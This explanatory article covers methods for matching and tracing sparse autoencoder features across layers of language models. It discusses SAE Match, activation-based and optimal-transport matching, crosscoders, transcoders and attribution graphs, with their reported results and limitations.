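Each term equals $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{A} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^{B} \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i^{A} \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^{B}$. Reordering the latents doesn't change the total of the squared lengths, so minimising the error is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products. If all directions have length one, this sum is the total cosine similarity.

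The pairs have to be chosen together. Suppose each layer has two latents, with these similarities:

| | Later latent 1 | Later latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Earlier latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A greedy method takes the best pair first, at 0.90, and then has to accept 0.10 for the remaining two latents, for a total of 1.00. The other pairing gives 0.80 and 0.85, for a total of 1.65. With 16,384 latents in each dictionary, the number of possible pairings has more than 60,000 digits. However, this is a linear assignment problem, so methods such as the Hungarian algorithm can find the pairing with the highest total without trying every one.

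Balagansky and his colleagues matched features across layers by comparing both encoder and decoder weights. In a test on layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using only the decoder weights worked about as well, but using only the encoder weights worked poorly. This may be because an encoder also has to suppress interference from overlapping features, and the pattern of overlaps can change between layers.

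### Folding the thresholds into the weights

The *Gemma Scope* SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. All their decoder directions have length one, so comparing the directions ignores how strongly the latents fire. The thresholds contain some of this information, since they grow along with the residual stream. SAE Match therefore moves them into the weights, a step the group calls folding. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder row of latent $i$ and $b_i$ is its offset, the new values are

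$$\mathbf{e}_i' = \frac{\mathbf{e}_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i' = \theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a latent with a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 6 adds $6\,\mathbf{d}$ to the reconstruction. After folding, the pre-activation is 3 and the decoder vector is $2\,\mathbf{d}$, so the latent still adds $6\,\mathbf{d}$. The folded vector is the smallest contribution the latent can make when it is active. Matching folded vectors compares size as well as direction and gives more weight to latents with high thresholds.

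Folding reduced the matching error on folded weights, as expected, because folded matching minimises that error. The better evidence for folding is that a language model judged more of the folded pairs to have similar meanings, and that the paired latents fired together more often.

For layers that are far apart, SAE Match can chain the permutations between neighbouring layers:

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\,P^{(A \to B)}$$

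If latent 5 in layer $A$ matches latent 12 in layer $B$, and latent 12 matches latent 3 in layer $C$, chaining the matches pairs latent 5 with latent 3. A mistake at any step carries over to all later layers. If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five steps in a five-step chain would be right only 59% of the time.

### How well SAE Match works on Gemma 2

Balagansky and his colleagues tested the method on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They gave GPT-4o mini the Neuronpedia descriptions of two matched latents and asked whether their meanings were the same, possibly the same or different. GPT-4o mini labeled almost no pairs "same" in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after the tenth layer. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Chained permutations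 worked adequately for nearby layers, but for layers farther apart their results diverged from those of matching the two layers directly.

The group mainly blames the early failures on uneven sparsity. The canonical SAEs for layers 0 to 4 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar values, the matched latents explained considerably more of the variance. But uneven sparsity can't explain all the failures, because "same" matches were still rare from layer 5 to layer 10, where the canonical values stay between 68 and 77.

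Another explanation the group gives is that early latents are harder to describe. The rate at which matched latents fired together was also lower in early layers but didn't fall to zero, so some of the pairs that GPT-4o mini rejected may have been correct. GPT-2's "panic" latents show how this could happen. Neuronpedia describes the one at layer 3 as responding to "feelings of fear or distress" and the one at layer 4 as responding to "a sense of urgency or crisis". Someone who read only these descriptions might not match the two latents, but their activations have a correlation of 0.99.

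In another test, the researchers skipped one layer of the model. They encoded the activation vector before the skipped layer, reordered the latents to match those of the next layer, and decoded them with that layer's dictionary. Beyond the tenth layer, this did little damage to the model's predictions. However, passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well, so the result mostly reflects how little a single late layer changes the residual stream. The test does show that the matching was not meaningless, because a meaningless matching would have scrambled the vector.

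The group also compared five sparsity levels on layers 20 and 21. The variance explained by matched latents peaked at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active latents, the SAEs reconstruct less, and with more than 100, there are more chances to match a latent wrongly. But the damage to the model's predictions kept shrinking as L0 rose. An L0 of about 70 is therefore best by only one of the two measures, and only for this pair of layers.

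### When features split, merge or appear

A permutation gives every latent exactly one partner, even a latent for a feature that the layer has just created. When the group sorted the matches between layers 19 and 20 by error, the pairs with the largest errors had unrelated meanings. Ghosh and colleagues compared training runs and found that such weak pairs can occur even when the encoder and decoder matchings agree.

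A permutation can't represent merging or splitting, because it pairs each earlier latent with exactly one later latent. In the table of similarities above, both earlier latents resemble later latent 1 more than later latent 2. If the model has merged two features, both should be linked to later latent 1, but a permutation must link one of them to later latent 2. Similarly, when several specific latents replace a general one, a permutation can link the general latent to only one of them. Dictionaries split features even when the model doesn't, so this problem would remain if every feature passed through the layers unchanged.

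An error cutoff helps with new features by leaving poor matches unpaired. In the layer-skipping test, reconstruction was generally better when the researchers used the next layer's decoder directions only for low-error pairs. They acknowledge that some features don't match one to one and that following them will require more sophisticated methods.

### Matching by what activates together

Balcells and colleagues had taken a different approach and compared when latents fire. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and calculated four measures of similarity for every pair of latents in adjacent layers, or about 6.6 billion pairs. Two of the measures have a direction:

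$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{later active} \mid \text{earlier active})$$

$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{earlier active} \mid \text{later active})$$

Measures of necessity and sufficiency can detect a feature becoming more specific. A latent at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. Necessity is high because the layer 4 latent fires almost only when the layer 2 latent does, but sufficiency is lower because the layer 2 latent often fires without it. Matching latents one-to-one with a permutation would not show this relationship.

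A latent can also depend on several earlier ones. One latent at layer 2 responds to mentions of Estonia, and when it is active, two latents at layer 1 are also active at least 99.9% of the time. One of these responds to places in the Baltic region and the other to place names, especially in Estonia. The group compares this to an AND gate, which is on only when both of its inputs are on. An AND gate is also always on when both inputs are, and the 99.9% figure doesn't show that the layer 2 latent is active whenever both earlier ones are.

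The group counted a latent as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent in the next layer. By this strict standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. In Gemma 2, by contrast, the later layers matched better. The two studies used different models, SAEs and definitions of a match, so it isn't clear whether the models themselves differ.

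A latent might also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn its feature. If so, the feature should show up in that SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues measured the error along the directions of the missing latents and found no sign of their features. They suggest these features had split or merged.

Activation-based matching doesn't require two layers to use the same directions, but it needs a lot of text, and rare latents may fire together too few times for a reliable estimate. It also measures only correlation, and two latents could respond to the same word without either affecting the other. In experiments that switched off earlier latents, the effect on later ones was only weakly related to the correlation between them.

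### Tracing where a feature came from

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, went back to comparing weights but dropped the one-to-one rule. They start with a latent in the residual stream after a layer and work backwards. They look for the most similar decoder direction in three earlier places: the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. The similarities suggest where the feature came from:

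| Close match in the earlier residual stream | Close match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The layer passed the feature on |
| Yes | Yes | The layer processed an existing feature |
| No | Yes | The layer created the feature |
| No | No | Unexplained |

The method can represent one latent splitting into several, because several later latents can share a predecessor. It would still miss several latents merging into one, because it keeps only the best match from each place. A version that keeps several matches could show both, but the group mainly studied the simpler version.

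In Gemma 2 2B, the share of active latents that seemed to come from the MLP alone fell after layer 18, while the share carried over from the previous layer rose. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features. In the first six layers, many latents had no active predecessor, which is consistent with the poor matches in early layers in the SAE Match tests.

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether a predecessor affects the latent it is matched to. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted the predecessor's contribution and checked whether the later latent switched off. Removing the most similar predecessor worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. This is evidence of a causal link, which the SAE Match study's comparisons of descriptions couldn't provide.

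The researchers also used the links for steering. They started with ten latents for scientific subjects such as dark matter and quantum theory, traced related latents through the model, and weakened them in many layers at once. This suppressed the topic with less harm to the text than weakening only the original ten. Strengthening a topic in many layers also worked but could make the text less coherent.

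### What similar directions miss

Many causal connections link latents whose directions aren't similar. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for such connections in Pythia-160M. They studied groups of three latents: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the MLP output of layer 8, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. On tokens where the first two were active, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the target. They called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations.

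In 88% of the 38,125 strong effects found, neither of the first two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target, and even a cutoff of 0.4 would have missed 62%. But when the MLP latent and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70% of the effects were strong, compared with 14.5% overall. High cosine similarity is therefore good evidence of a connection, but its absence does little to rule one out.

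The result was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, where 54% of the strong effects had both similarities below 0.7. The researchers tested only their 30,000 top-ranked candidates in that model, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

"Strong" may also be an overstatement. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so its standard deviation is small if it is calculated over all tokens. A latent that fires with a strength of 1 on one token in 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a change of only 6% of its normal strength would count as strong.

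Matching identifies which latent continues a feature, while Droste and colleagues studied which latents affect one another, so the 88% is also not an error rate for matching. A latent for Texas can help activate a latent for Austin even though the two stand for different things. A matching method could therefore find every continuation correctly and still miss most of the model's computation.

### Comparing the contexts that activate two latents

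In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (May 2026), Cao, Do and Thai argue that decoder directions from distant layers are hard to compare because the SAEs learned to reconstruct vectors with different distributions. Their method instead compares the contexts that activate each latent. It collects the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly and weights each one in proportion to the latent's activation. It then represents these tokens by their activation vectors at one shared layer, regardless of which layer the latent comes from.

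Each latent is now a weighted cloud of points in the same space. The distance between two clouds is the smallest total cost of turning one into the other by moving weight between points:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{T} \sum_{p,q} T_{pq}\; c(\mathbf{z}_p, \mathbf{z}_q)$$

Here $T_{pq}$ is the weight moved from context $p$ to context $q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit between their vectors. Suppose one latent fires on "dog" and "cat" and another on "puppy" and "kitten". They never fire on the same token, so their activations aren't positively correlated, but the distance between the two latents is small because the words have similar vectors. Scaling all of a latent's activations by the same factor doesn't change the weights, so the method doesn't need folding.

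Cao and colleagues matched 100 latents in each setting and had a language model judge whether the paired latents had similar meanings. The table gives the percentage it accepted when each method matched the two layers directly:

| Model and site | Layers | Optimal transport | Feature flow | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
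| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The new method did best in every row, but its large advantage was on MLP outputs, where there is little reason for a direction to recur from layer to layer. On the residual stream, the usual setting for SAE Match, it was only slightly better than feature flow. The test also favours the new method somewhat, because the method selects latents with similar activating tokens and the language model judged descriptions written from those tokens. When the researchers replaced latents with their matches and ran GPT-2, these three methods gave nearly identical losses for layers 5 and 6, from 3.774 to 3.776.

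Chaining matches through neighbouring layers usually made the older methods worse. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, it lowered SAE Match's score from 22.2% to 6.8%. Even the best direct method found a similar latent for less than a quarter of the latents at that distance, and many of the latents may have no counterpart in the other layer.

Li recommends that studies of different seeds report how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, alongside their cosine similarity. Studies of different layers could do the same. Comparing effects would be a stricter test than asking a language model to compare two descriptions, especially for steering, where a researcher needs the matched latent to have the right effect.

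### One dictionary for all layers

Another option is to train a single dictionary on several layers, so that features don't have to be matched afterwards. This also avoids some duplication. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training a separate SAE for each layer takes a lot of compute and often produces redundant features.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) introduced the simplest version, the multi-layer SAE. It is an ordinary SAE trained on residual-stream vectors from every layer, so each latent has the same decoder direction across layers. For a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could be different for another token. The researchers had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

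Latents were active at more layers in larger models, where neighbouring layers have more similar activation vectors. The original result may have arisen because layers represent the same features in somewhat different coordinates. The researchers trained transformations between layers to correct for this, but the findings were much the same. A shared dictionary gives latents consistent numbers across layers, but it doesn't guarantee that a single latent will represent a feature throughout the model.

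A crosscoder gives each latent a separate decoder direction for every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in what they called a preliminary note. In its basic form, the encoder reads all the layers together and produces one list of activations, from which the decoder reconstructs every layer:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}$$

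A single latent can now represent a feature whose direction changes between layers. The lengths of the latent's decoder vectors show where the feature is present and how strongly. If they are 0, 1 and 2 at three successive layers, the feature appears at the second layer and doubles in strength at the third.

The drawback is that this pattern is the same for every token, because a latent has only one activation value across all layers. If a model detects an easy example of a concept at layer 5 and a difficult one at layer 12, a single crosscoder latent can't represent both correctly. The multi-layer SAE results suggest that such variation is common. The crosscoder also uses later layers to reconstruct earlier ones, so it can show that a feature persists but not what caused it.

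Crosscoders can also compare different versions of a model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses them to follow concepts during training, since separate SAEs for each saved copy of the model would have the same matching problem as separate SAEs for each layer. Crosscoders for very small models need only modest compute. *Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes all-layer crosscoders for a model with 33 million parameters, and all training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

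### Transcoders

None of these dictionaries describes the step that turns one layer's features into the next layer's. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) approaches this by replacing the MLP itself. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \big\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \big(W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

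The result is a wider MLP in which only a few units are active at once. Because transcoder latents write to the residual stream and read from it, their connections can be calculated from the weights. Latent $i$ in one layer changes the pre-activation of latent $j$ in a later layer by

$$f_i\;(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder row of latent $j$. If latent $i$ has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5. This counts only the direct path along the residual stream, and leaves out the model's rescaling steps and any path through attention or other MLPs. With two SAEs this calculation would skip the MLP between them, where the effect of one latent on another depends on which neurons are active.

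A chain of such connections from the prompt to the output is a circuit made of features. Building one introduces a new source of error, because a transcoder approximates one of the model's computations and could reproduce its results by a different method. An SAE approximates only a vector that the model computed.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. If several layers strengthen the same feature, each transcoder may need its own latent for it, which makes the circuit longer. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this because each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* uses one to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model and builds attribution graphs, which show how the active latents influence one another and the output on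 a particular prompt.

The extra connections need many more weights. For a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 2 2B, per-layer transcoders need 26 sets of decoder directions, while a cross-layer transcoder needs $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$. All the layers also have to be trained together. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that storing one billion tokens of activations from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes.

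The same report compares cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 by measuring the share of influence in a graph that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from reconstruction errors. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic, so someone with limited computing power might reasonably choose per-layer ones.

The best-known example is the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In Gemma 2 2B, the graph has latents for Texas that activate latents for saying "Austin", as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes tests of this circuit on a similar prompt. Suppressing the Texas latents changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing those for "capital" changed it to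 Texas. Adding a latent for California produced Sacramento. These results are good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, though they don't show how much of the answer depends on the direct paths.

Other circuits may partly reflect how transcoders divide up a computation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* studies how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found some very narrow latents, such as one that fires only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Earlier work on the same task without transcoders described the computation somewhat differently. Attribution graphs for addition also show separate latents for particular combinations of numbers, although there is evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The joint report describes this as transcoders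 "shattering" the geometry, much as an SAE can represent the days of the week with seven unconnected latents.

Each attribution graph also describes only one prompt, so a graph of a model adding 57 and 39 doesn't, by itself, show how the model adds numbers in general. The original graphs didn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another, but Neuronpedia (2026) now lists a tool that traces attention. Reconstruction error is a more basic obstacle. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce enters the graph as an error node, which influences the output but can't be interpreted. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these nodes are sometimes so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits.
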